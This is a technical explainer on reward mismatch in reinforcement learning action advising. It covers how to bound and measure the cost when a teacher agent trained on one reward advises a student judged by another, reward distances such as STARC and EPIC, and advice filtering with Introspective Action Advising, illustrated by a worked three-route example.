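# Reward mismatch between a teacher agent and its student, and how the teacher can re-optimise its policy for the target reward

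## How one agent teaches another, and what changes when their rewards differ

Action advising is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The teacher is an agent that has finished training and has a policy, a rule for choosing actions. It suggests actions to a second agent, the student, while the student is still learning. Good suggestions reduce the trial and error the student needs.

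The teacher suggests actions that are good under the reward it trained on. If the student's designers judge the student by a different reward, the teacher may repeatedly recommend an action that is wrong for the student. The designers can withhold the bad suggestions or train the teacher further for the student's reward. Further training requires an estimate of that reward, and the student's own experience is the natural source.

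### States, rewards and policies

Researchers usually formalise the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of environment states, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The environment's dynamics are the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% as much, and at $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward a thousand steps later counts for about 37% as much. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

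A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow time $t$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. Both depend on the reward function $R$, so changing $R$ can change every value even if the environment stays the same.

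A common way to store a policy is the softmax. Each action has a number, its logit $\theta(s,a)$, and

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

Because the probabilities of a student's actions sum to one, lowering the probability of one action raises that of others, which may be the wrong ones. *UOPD* (2026), a paper on training a student model under a teacher's supervision, gives an example with three actions. One learning rule lowers the probability of an action that succeeds but that the student takes too often, and some of that probability goes to an action that fails. Imitating the teacher's action instead lowers the probability of the failing action.

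### Advice during learning

At time $t$ the student reaches state $s_t$. The teacher observes the state and either suggests an action from its own policy $\pi^T$ or gives no advice. The student takes the suggested action, or chooses its own if there is none. The environment returns a reward and the next state, and the student learns from the result. Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020) call this arrangement teacher-driven in their survey *Agents Teaching Agents*. In the learner-driven kind, the student first asks for advice, for example when it has little confidence in its own policy, and the teacher then decides whether advice is worth giving.

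Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning*, express the rule with an indicator $H(s)$, equal to 1 where the teacher advises and 0 elsewhere. In one line, with $\pi^S$ for the student's policy, the agents together follow a mixed behaviour policy:

$$\mu(a \mid s) = H(s)\,\pi^T(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - H(s)\bigr)\,\pi^S(a \mid s)$$

The student's data therefore come from $\mu$ rather than $\pi^S$, which is a problem for learning rules based on the assumption that an agent generates its own data. Campbell and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the student's update on an advised step by $\pi^S(a \mid s)/\pi^T(a \mid s)$. For example, if the teacher takes an action with probability 0.8 and the student takes it with probability 0.2, the update is multiplied by 0.25.

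In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) let a human teacher step in and supply the student's action in a particular state. Rosenstein and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller* that this teacher influences the student only indirectly, through the action's effects on the environment and through the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between how well things went and how well the student had estimated they would go. If the supplied action turns out worse than estimated, the update pushes the student away from it. Rosenstein and Barto's own student also moves directly towards the supervisor's action, whatever the outcome, and this pull weakens as a state becomes familiar.

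When the teacher's and student's rewards differ, a student that learns only from the consequences of its actions can eventually discard bad advice, though it wastes experience before doing so. If the student also copies its teacher, it keeps moving towards the bad action for as long as the copying lasts.

### Torrey and Taylor's four rules

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, replaced the human teacher with a trained agent and limited it to $n$ pieces of advice. They set the limit because human students have little patience, some domains restrict communication, and too much advice could hinder a student very different from its teacher. The agents need only share a set of actions. They may use different learning algorithms and represent the state differently, and the teacher has no access to the student's internals.

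Later papers kept most of this and made some of it stricter. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) formalises the setup. The teacher chooses between advising an action and giving "no advice" until its budget runs out, after which it can only give "no advice". The student always follows the advice it receives. Campbell and colleagues also assume that the student always follows advice, and they require the teacher and student to share a state space as well as actions.

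Torrey and Taylor's question was when to spend the budget. They compared four rules, three of which use a threshold $t$ on the importance of a state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q$ is the teacher's own value function. A state is important when the return depends heavily on which action is taken, for example when one move wins and another loses.

| Rule | When the teacher advises, while budget remains | Extra information it needs |
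|---|---|---|
| Early advising | In every state, from the start | None |
| Importance advising | When $I(s) \ge t$ | The teacher's Q-function |
| Mistake correcting | When $I(s) \ge t$ and the student's intended action differs from the teacher's | The student's announcement of its intended action |
| Predictive advising | As in mistake correcting, with a predicted action in place of the announced one | A classifier fitted to the student's past behaviour |

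In the arcade game Pac-Man, Torrey and Taylor let the teacher give 1,000 pieces of advice, roughly half the steps of one well-played episode, and measured the area under the student's learning curve. Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising. Early advising greatly helped students with a simple 16-feature description of the game, but made no significant difference for those with a more heavily engineered 7-feature description. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting for the 16-feature students, even though its classifier was right only 79% of the time. In Mountain Car, a simpler task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a slope, the gains were smaller and the classifier was right only about 44 to 59% of the time. For each pairing, Torrey and Taylor reported the best of ten thresholds, so these results reflect the rules' performance after tuning.

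No teacher in these experiments harmed its student, but every teacher had the same reward as its student. Even 16-feature Pac-Man teachers, which average about 2,600 points, sped up the learning of 7-feature students that go on to reach 3,800. The teacher uses its own value function, and therefore its own reward, to judge how important a state is and whether the student's action is a mistake. If the student has a different reward, mistake correcting can replace a right action with a wrong one, and it will use its advice budget to do so in the states where the choice looks most important under the teacher's reward.

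Much of the later research still focused on the timing of advice. Fachantidis and colleagues had the teacher learn when to advise, and *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the similarity of state features to decide when to ask for advice.

### When the teacher's best policy is not the student's

Most of this literature assumes that an optimal policy in the teacher's task is also optimal in the student's, and Campbell and colleagues state this explicitly. Fachantidis and colleagues build the assumption into their notation by setting the two agents' rewards and goals equal. Da Silva and colleagues assume a teacher competent in the learner's task, and their classification of transfer methods marks knowledge from a different agent in a different task as "Not useful" because the tasks would be completely unrelated. That reasoning leaves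 out the many cases where two tasks share nearly everything except what counts as success. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address these cases in *Adaptive Action Advising with Different Rewards*.

The training reward is the reward function that shaped the teacher's policy, and the target reward is the one the designers use to judge the student. $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{target}}(\pi)$ are the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under these two rewards. A reward mismatch occurs when the policies that maximise $J_{\text{train}}$ do not maximise $J_{\text{target}}$.

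A teacher and student can have different reward values without a mismatch, provided the same actions are best under both. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, trained five teachers to reach the same corner of a grid, with arrival rewards from 5 to 100 and step penalties from 0.01 to 1. The shortest path gives the highest total reward for all five, so the best actions are the same. Differences in scale can still disrupt an advising rule with a fixed threshold, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies $I(s)$ by ten. In a separate experiment, Mesto and Cruz moved the goal to another corner, which changes the best actions. They describe the reward structure there as constant because arrival always gives 10 and each step subtracts 0.1, but the MDP's reward function has changed because the arrival reward is now in a different cell.

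Rosenstein and Barto studied an early, mild case of reward mismatch. Their supervisor drove a simulated two-joint robotic arm straight to its goal at top speed, while the learner's reward penalised effort. The supervisor's path required 258 newton-metre-seconds of effort. After 5,000 trials the learner had reduced this to about 228, against 216 for the best solution they observed. On a real arm, the learner cut effort by roughly 20% within 120 trials, while average movement time rose from 4.16 to 4.34 seconds. The teacher was still useful because reaching the goal mattered under both objectives, and copying it gave the learner a working solution from the first trial.

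The teacher's and student's rewards differ more in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies lane changes on a highway. The teacher trained on a reward equal to the distance the car moves in each time step. The student's reward combines a collision penalty, a speed term and progress towards a target lane. The teacher takes over when a measure of safety cost passes an adaptive threshold. The full method raised average speed by 6.90% and cut the crash ratio by 75% compared with a standard constrained-learning baseline. It also adjusts how the student values actions and weights its samples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the differing rewards.

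The danger is negative transfer, in which a student does worse with help than without it. This can happen even when the help looks reasonable. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent in a simple version of the game Kangaroo learned near-optimal behaviour unaided, but the rule "go up whenever you are on a ladder" made its learning markedly worse. The conflict appeared when the experimenters combined this advice with reward shaping, which gives extra reward for intermediate steps. The agent then recovered only two of the three rules of good play, whereas it recovered all three with either aid alone. Losing one rule of three is weak evidence, and the advice was a general rule given in advance rather than step by step, but the example does show a relevant conflict between advice and reward.

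### Two meanings of a wrong reward

"Reward misspecification" most often refers to a reward that fails to express what its designer wanted. Ontañón's *Action Guidance* gives an example from real-time strategy games, where designers use reward shaping because wins are too rare to learn from. Agents sometimes learn to collect the shaped reward and neglect the true objective. The phrase can also describe a reward that suits the teacher's task but not the student's. Rosenstein and Barto's supervisor, for example, was rightly asked for speed, but the learner had a different task. From here on, the subject is reward mismatch in this second sense.

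A mismatch between teacher and student rewards poses the same technical problem as a badly specified reward. In both cases, a policy is good under one reward, but the goal is a policy that is good under another, about which information is incomplete. The cases differ in where that information comes from. A student in a new task receives samples of the target reward at every step. A designer whose written reward does not capture what people want has no such signal and must use another source, such as human judgement. Both problems can occur together. If the student's reward also fails to capture what people want, a teacher that adapts to it perfectly will teach the same fault.

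A reward mismatch is also distinct from a change in dynamics, where the same action has a different result, and from a difference in observations, where the agents perceive the same situation through different features. Torrey and Taylor's teachers handled different features while the reward stayed fixed. Agents can also differ in how heavily they discount future rewards, which is easier to overlook. Fachantidis and colleagues point out that a far-sighted teacher may recommend a move that helps only if the student keeps following the teacher's policy, which a short-sighted beginner will not do. Teachers can also be adapted for reasons other than a reward mismatch. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024), the teacher learns to act in ways its student can match, with the task reward unchanged.

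How much a repair can achieve depends on what has changed. If only the reward has changed, the teacher's policy still contains skills that work in the student's environment, and further training can build on them. If the dynamics have changed too, part of the problem remains even with a perfect estimate of the new reward. Huang and colleagues' teacher was trained in a simpler driving environment and on a different reward, so it may have both problems.

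The first step is to measure how much target return the student loses by following the teacher. The size and spread of that loss inform the choice between filtering the advice, as Campbell and colleagues do, and changing the teacher. Changing the teacher requires a reward model, a function fitted to the student's recorded experience that predicts the target reward. Re-optimisation continues training the teacher's existing policy against that model. The last step is to check the new policy against rewards from the environment itself, because a policy can score well on a faulty reward model and still give bad advice.

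## Measuring how much the wrong reward costs

The cost of a reward mismatch is the target return that the teacher's policy gives up. For a policy $\pi$, the loss is

$$L(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{target}}(\pi') - J_{\text{target}}(\pi)$$

The maximum is the best return that any policy can achieve under the target reward. The loss, which many papers call regret, is zero when $\pi$ is already optimal for that reward and positive otherwise. It applies to following the teacher's policy from start to finish, so a student that takes only some of the advice can lose more or less than this.

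### A choice between three routes

Suppose an agent can take one of three routes to its destination. Route A is 3 steps through mud, route B is 5 dry steps, and route C is 4 steps over a bridge. The training reward is −1 for each step and −4 for crossing the bridge, with no penalty for mud. The target reward is −1 for each step, −7 for mud and −8 for the bridge. The mud and bridge penalties apply once per trip, and there is no discounting, so the return is the sum of the rewards.

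| Route | Training return | Target return | Change | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 steps, mud | −3 | −10 | −7 | 0.90 |
| B: 5 steps, dry | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0.095 |
| C: 4 steps, bridge | −8 | −12 | −4 | 0.005 |

The teacher has learned to take A nine times out of ten. Its expected target return is

$$0.90(-10) + 0.095(-5) + 0.005(-12) = -9.535$$

The best possible target return is −5, from route B, so the teacher's loss is 4.535. A greedy teacher, which always takes its most probable action, would choose A every time and have a loss of 5. The actual teacher does slightly better because its policy is still partly random, so it sometimes takes B.

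The designers can estimate the teacher's target return without knowing the formula for the target reward, by running the teacher in the student's environment and adding up the rewards it receives. In this example, the return of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so an average over 100 trips has a standard error of about 0.15.

The best achievable return is harder to obtain, because finding it means solving the student's task. Any policy that beats the teacher gives a lower bound on the loss, but an upper bound has to come from theory. For example, if the teacher averages −9.5 and a partly trained student averages −6, the loss is at least 3.5.

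### An upper limit on the loss

Let $R$ be the training reward and $R'$ the target reward, with expected returns $J$ and $J'$. The largest difference between the two rewards is

$$\delta = \max_{s,a} |R(s,a) - R'(s,a)|$$

Assume the teacher and student have the same dynamics, starting states and discount factor. Let $\pi$ be an optimal policy for $R$, and $\pi'$ an optimal policy for $R'$.

Take any fixed policy $\rho$. Because the dynamics are the same, $\rho$ visits the same states and takes the same actions with the same probabilities, whichever reward applies. At each step the two rewards differ by at most $\delta$, so

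$$|J'(\rho) - J(\rho)| \le \delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound on the loss then takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
J'(\pi') &\le J(\pi') + \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} && \text{(the inequality above, with } \rho = \pi'\text{)}\\
&\le J(\pi) + \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} && \text{(}\pi \text{ is optimal for } R\text{)}\\
&\le J'(\pi) + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma} && \text{(the inequality above, with } \rho = \pi\text{)}
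\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting $J'(\pi)$ from both sides gives

$$L(\pi) \le \frac{2\max_{s,a}|R(s,a) - R'(s,a)|}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor of 2 is there because the training reward can both overstate the value of the teacher's policy and understate the value of the better one.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves the same bound for every state and first action. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the optimal value functions for the two rewards. The next reward contributes at most $\delta$ to this difference, and all later rewards together contribute at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore $\Delta \le \delta + \gamma\Delta$, so $\Delta \le \delta/(1-\gamma)$. A similar argument for the teacher's fixed policy gives the other half of the bound.

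Real teachers are rarely exactly optimal, even for their own reward. If the teacher's training return is $\varepsilon$ below the best, this adds $\varepsilon$ to the second line of the derivation and to the bound. The teacher in the example has an expected training return of −3.215 against a best of −3, so its $\varepsilon$ is 0.215. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019) also restate their lemma for an arbitrary policy in the supplement to a later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*.

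To apply the bound to the three routes, we can treat the choice of route as one decision whose reward is the return of the whole trip. The sum over time then has a single term, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 1. The largest change in return is 7, for route A, so the bound is 14. The greedy teacher loses 5, which is well within the bound.

The bound depends on how the designers divide up the task. A trip can last 5 steps, so if they count each step as a separate decision, the bound becomes $2 \times 5 \times 7 = 70$. This calculation allows for a 7-point difference at every step, although a trip incurs the mud charge only once.

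The bound is larger for longer tasks, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 200 times the largest reward difference $\delta$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ reaches 0.5.

Even so, no factor smaller than 2 works for every task. Suppose two actions are equally good under the training reward and the teacher always takes the first. If the target reward is $\delta$ lower for that action and $\delta$ higher for the other, the teacher loses exactly $2\delta$ at every step.

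### Reusing policies under a new reward

Barreto and colleagues derived the bound as part of a method for reusing old policies when only the reward changes. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w$, where the features $\phi$ describe what happens and the weights $w$ give the value of each feature. In the three-route example, the features are the number of steps, whether the route has mud and whether it has a bridge. The training weights are $(-1, 0, -4)$ and the target weights are $(-1, -7, -8)$.

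The successor features $\psi_\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The value function is the product of these totals and the weights:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \psi_\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Route A has the totals $(3, 1, 0)$. Multiplying them by the training weights gives −3, and multiplying them by the target weights gives −10. An agent that has stored its successor features can therefore compute the value of its old policy under a new reward without any new trips, if it knows the new weights. If it doesn't, it can estimate them by regression on observed rewards.

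In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest value under the new reward across all its stored policies. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement and prove that, with exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. In the three-route example, a single stored teacher is enough. Its successor features give values of −10, −5 and −12 for the three routes, so the improved policy takes B and loses nothing.

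With approximate values, their bound on the loss of the improved policy is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w' - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $w'$ holds the target weights, $w_j$ the weights for which stored policy $j$ is optimal, $\phi_{\max}$ the length of the longest feature vector and $\epsilon$ the largest error in the value estimates. The bound depends on the distance to the closest earlier task, so a large collection of teachers is useful if one of them trained on a similar reward.

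This bound is an even looser estimate of the loss than the previous one. For the three routes, treated as one decision, the longest feature vector has length 5 and the weights are about 8.06 apart, so the bound is about 81 for a policy whose actual loss is zero. The distance between weights is more useful for comparing teachers, and Barreto and colleagues suggest using it to decide which stored policies to keep.

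One test of the method was a four-room navigation task, in which an agent collected or avoided three classes of object on its way to a goal. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and gave the classes new values. The method's average return was more than double that of an earlier policy-reuse method, which had about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning. In a simulated robotic-arm task, the agent trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8.

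The agents had considerable help in these tests. They received a signal whenever the task changed, and the arm's features were its distances from all 12 targets, including the 8 it had not trained on. A teacher whose features leave out something the target reward depends on would do worse. For example, if the features do not record mud, no choice of weights can penalise route A for it.

### Why the size of the difference can mislead

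Rewards can change enormously without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a class of such changes, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds to each transition from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

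Over a trajectory, these extra rewards cancel in pairs. The first two discounted terms are

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

After $T$ steps the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect. In tasks that end, setting the potential to zero at the end also removes the first term.

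In the three-route example, if the designers added 100 to the target reward for entering the mud and subtracted 100 for leaving it, Route A's return would still be −10 and the greedy teacher would still lose 5. But the largest difference between step rewards would rise to 100, and the bound for 5 separate steps would rise from 70 to 1,000.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the undiscounted case through cycles. When an agent returns to a state, the extra rewards around the loop must add up to zero, or the agent may gain extra reward by repeating the loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the dynamics, because any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

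Adding the same constant to every route's target return also changes the bound without changing the loss. If the constant is 3.5, comparisons between the three routes stay the same, but the differences from the training returns become −3.5, 3.5 and −0.5. The largest absolute difference falls from 7 to 3.5, which halves the bound from 14 to 7.

A small change in the reward can reverse a close choice. Under the training reward, route A beats route B by 2 points, so a mud charge of 2.1 would make B better. The greedy teacher would then choose the wrong route on every trip but lose only 0.1 points each time. For any mud charge $m$ above 2 (with B still the best route), the loss per trip is $m - 2$, which gives the 5 points in the example. How often the teacher's action is wrong is therefore a poor measure of the loss.

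Small losses add up over a long task. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between actions $x$ and $y$, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$. The training reward is 0.51 for $x$ and 0.50 for $y$, and the target reward swaps these values. The two rewards differ by only 0.01 for each action, but a teacher that always takes $x$ has a target return of 500, while the best policy has 510. This loss is about 2% of the best return, but it is the entire difference between the best and worst possible returns, because 500 is the lowest return possible in this task.

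### A distance that ignores harmless changes

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue for dividing the loss by the range between the best and worst possible returns. On that scale, the teacher that always takes $x$ has a loss of 100%. In the three-route example, target returns range from −12 to −5, so the greedy teacher has a loss of 5/7, or about 71%, and the teacher with some randomness has a loss of about 65%.

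STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances between reward functions. The designer removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. One way to do the first step uses the value function of a fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that chooses actions at random:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') - V_\pi(s) + \gamma V_\pi(s')\right] = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

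This is the advantage of action $a$, the amount by which its value exceeds the fixed policy's average in that state. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to $Q_\pi$ and $V_\pi$, so it cancels. Averaging over next states also removes differences that do not affect expected reward. For example, a guaranteed reward of 1 becomes equivalent to an even chance of 0 or 2.

For the three routes, a policy that chooses at random has an average training return of −5.33 and an average target return of −9. Subtracting these averages leaves

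$$\text{training: } (2.33,\ 0.33,\ -2.67) \qquad \text{target: } (-1,\ 4,\ -3)$$

Dividing each list by its length (the square root of its sum of squares) removes differences of scale. Half the straight-line distance between the two scaled lists is 0.55, where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite ranking. The formula $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ gives the same number, where $\rho = 0.39$ is the correlation between the two lists.

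The designers can compute this distance without finding the best policy for either reward. They need both rewards, samples of the environment's transitions and an estimate of the fixed policy's value under each reward. The calculation uses the target reward at states and actions that the student may not have tried, so in practice they have to use a reward model learned from the student's experience.

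Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance gives an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, as a share of the range of returns. A small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that trusting the wrong reward causes a large loss for some pair of policies. The constants in these limits depend on the environment. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC version described here correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss of optimal policies.

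Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself, using a distance that runs from 0 to 2. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. This order was correct, but a designer who acted on any distance above 0.5 would have tried to fix a teacher that didn't need fixing.

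### Distances without the dynamics, and the problem of coverage

An earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), does not require the environment's dynamics. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping with averages instead. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$ when the action and the next state are independent random draws from distributions that the designer chooses. Let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over states drawn in the same way. The adjusted reward is

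$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\bigl[m(s') - \bar m\bigr]$$

Raising the potential of $s$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and $m(s)$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The distance is again $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. If the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the adjustment is a constant, so *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes EPIC directly from the correlation between the original rewards.

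EPIC also gives an upper limit on the loss, but the constant can be very large. It includes a factor $K$ that depends on how well the chosen transitions match those the optimal policies visit. With uniform coverage of 32 states and 4 actions, $K$ can be as high as 4,096. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. In Skalse and colleagues' random environments, its correlation with the loss was lower, at 0.778.

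The choice of transitions used to measure the distance between rewards matters a great deal. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a maze where an agent moves around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward and recorded their return under the true reward. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.19.

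| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Inferred from expert behaviour (state-only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

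Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward to make these measures fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The random policy rarely reaches that state and the expert goes to the real goal instead, so Mirage looks almost perfect on both sets of transitions. The mixture gets around the wall and then strays from the goal, so its transitions show the difference.

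The three-route example shows the same sensitivity. Its distance of 0.55 weights the routes equally. If the designers weight the routes by how often the teacher takes them, the correlation falls from 0.39 to −0.80 and the distance rises to 0.95. Route C makes the rewards look more alike because it is bad under both, but it counts for much less in the second weighting because the teacher takes it only once in 200 trips. Neither weighting is wrong, but a distance means little unless the designers also report which transitions they used and how they weighted them.

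The distance between two rewards reflects how they rank all policies, so even a well-measured distance does not give the loss of a particular teacher. Suppose the target returns were −3 for A, −8 for B and −5 for C. With equal weights, the distance from the training reward would be 0.60, slightly more than in the original example, but A would still be the best route, so the greedy teacher would lose nothing.

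This broader comparison is useful when the environment may change. Gleave and colleagues describe two grid-world rewards that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds, but are 0.27 apart under EPIC. One of them has a steep penalty for falling off a cliff. If the agent can slip, the best policy for that reward takes a safer path, while the best policy for the other does not change. A teacher trained on the wrong reward would therefore show no mistakes until slipping became possible.

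## Filtering the advice and leaving the teacher unchanged

A teacher trained on the wrong reward can still be useful without being changed. The designers can pass on only part of its advice, phase the advice out, or let the student learn how much to rely on it. These methods don't require a model of the target reward, so re-optimising the teacher is worthwhile only if it works better than they do.

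### Advising only where the values agree

Introspective Action Advising (IAA), the method of Campbell and colleagues, keeps the teacher's policy fixed and decides state by state whether to pass on its advice. IAA copies the value function that the teacher learned in its own task, $V_{\text{old}}$, and trains the copy, $V_{\text{new}}$, on the returns that the student observes in the target task. The teacher may advise in state $s$ only if

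$$|V_{\text{new}}(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s)| \le \epsilon$$

where the designers choose the threshold $\epsilon$. The reasoning is that if the teacher's policy earns about the same return in both tasks, its actions probably carry over.

Training a copy should take less data than learning a value function from scratch. But the copy starts out equal to the original, so the difference is zero and every state passes the test. IAA therefore allows for a burn-in, a period of $t_0$ steps in which the copy trains and the teacher gives no advice. A long burn-in makes the test more reliable but leaves the student without advice early in training, when advice is most useful.

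After the burn-in, when a state passes the test, the teacher gives advice with probability $\lambda^{t-t_0}$, where $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. The Atari experiments use $\lambda = 0.999999$, which halves this probability about every 693,000 steps. The advice becomes less frequent so that the student can find better actions, since an action that works equally well in both tasks may not be the best one in the new task.

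The copy should estimate the return the teacher's policy would get, so IAA weights the copy's updates on the student's own steps by $\pi^T(a \mid s)/\pi^S(a \mid s)$. This is the inverse of the ratio used for the student's updates on advised steps. Suppose a beginner picks each of the three routes a third of the time, for an average target return of −9. The weights are then 2.7 for A, 0.285 for B and 0.015 for C, and the weighted average is −9.535, which is the teacher's target return.

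Such weights can be very large. If the student takes A only once in 100 trips, that trip has a weight of 90. Huang and colleagues clip the ratio they apply to teacher-controlled steps and describe the result as a sample weight rather than an unbiased correction.

### Tests in Gridworld and Atari

Campbell and colleagues first tested IAA in a Gridworld with four connected rooms. The teacher had learned to reach a goal without any doors to open, while the student had to fetch a key and unlock a door first. They report that, over 10 random seeds of 500,000 steps each, IAA raised the reward by 66% compared with learning alone, and decaying advice without the filter raised it by 48%. The average final returns in their appendix (0.95 and 0.85, against 0.53 for learning alone) imply larger gains of 79% and 60%, but IAA still has the larger gain.

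Advising the student at every step produced no useful policy, so most of the improvement over constant advice came from letting the advice fade. The filter was also very loose in this test, with no burn-in and a default threshold of 0.9 in a task where no method's average return exceeded 0.95. The filter mattered more in a second version, where the student had to travel from the bottom rooms to the top and more of the advice was wrong. IAA still gave a modest gain there, with more variation between runs, while decaying advice did much worse than before.

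The Atari tests used one teacher, trained on the game Air Raid, and ten other games as targets. Each result is an average of four runs of 10 million steps and is compared with a student learning alone.

| Method | Games improved | Worst result | Median | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAA | 9 of 10 | −10% | 4.6% | 99% |
| Decaying advice, no filter | 7 of 10 | −48% | 5.4% | 93% |
| Imitation term that fades during training | 8 of 10 | −21% | 3.6% | 43% |
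| Fine-tuning all the teacher's weights | 3 of 10 | −90% | −3.0% | 73% |

The filter's clearest benefit is that it avoids large losses. Five of its nine gains are small. Four are below 5%, and in the fifth, Pitfall, the average scores with and without help both round to −4. IAA also had an advantage over the other methods, because Campbell and colleagues ran it with three thresholds and kept the best one for each game after seeing the final scores.

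The filter can also hold back useful advice. In Beam Rider, students scored 2,365 with decaying advice, 1,754 with IAA and 1,673 when learning alone.

None of these tests changes the best behaviour by changing only the reward. The closest is a Gridworld test in which one agent received a reward only at the goal and the other also received penalties for leaving the best path. IAA still helped, though less than when the agents had the same kind of reward. But both rewards favour the same behaviour, so the test did not involve a reward mismatch.

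### What the filter does on the three routes

At the start of a trip, the teacher's value is −3.215 under the training reward and −9.535 under the target reward. The difference is 6.32, so the rule blocks the advice when $\epsilon = 1$. If the copy moves a tenth of the way to the new value on each trip, it differs from the original value by 0.63 after one trip and 1.20 after two, so the blocking starts after the second trip.

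This is the right decision because even a beginner who chooses at random does better than the teacher, averaging −9. Campbell and colleagues justify early advice by assuming that the teacher beats random actions, but that assumption can be false under a reward mismatch.

But blocking the advice doesn't direct the student to B. It also removes the teacher's occasional suggestions of B, because the test applies to the teacher's whole policy in that state. Campbell and colleagues first define the test for single actions, and that version would block A and C but pass B. It would pass B only because B's return happens to be −5 under both rewards.

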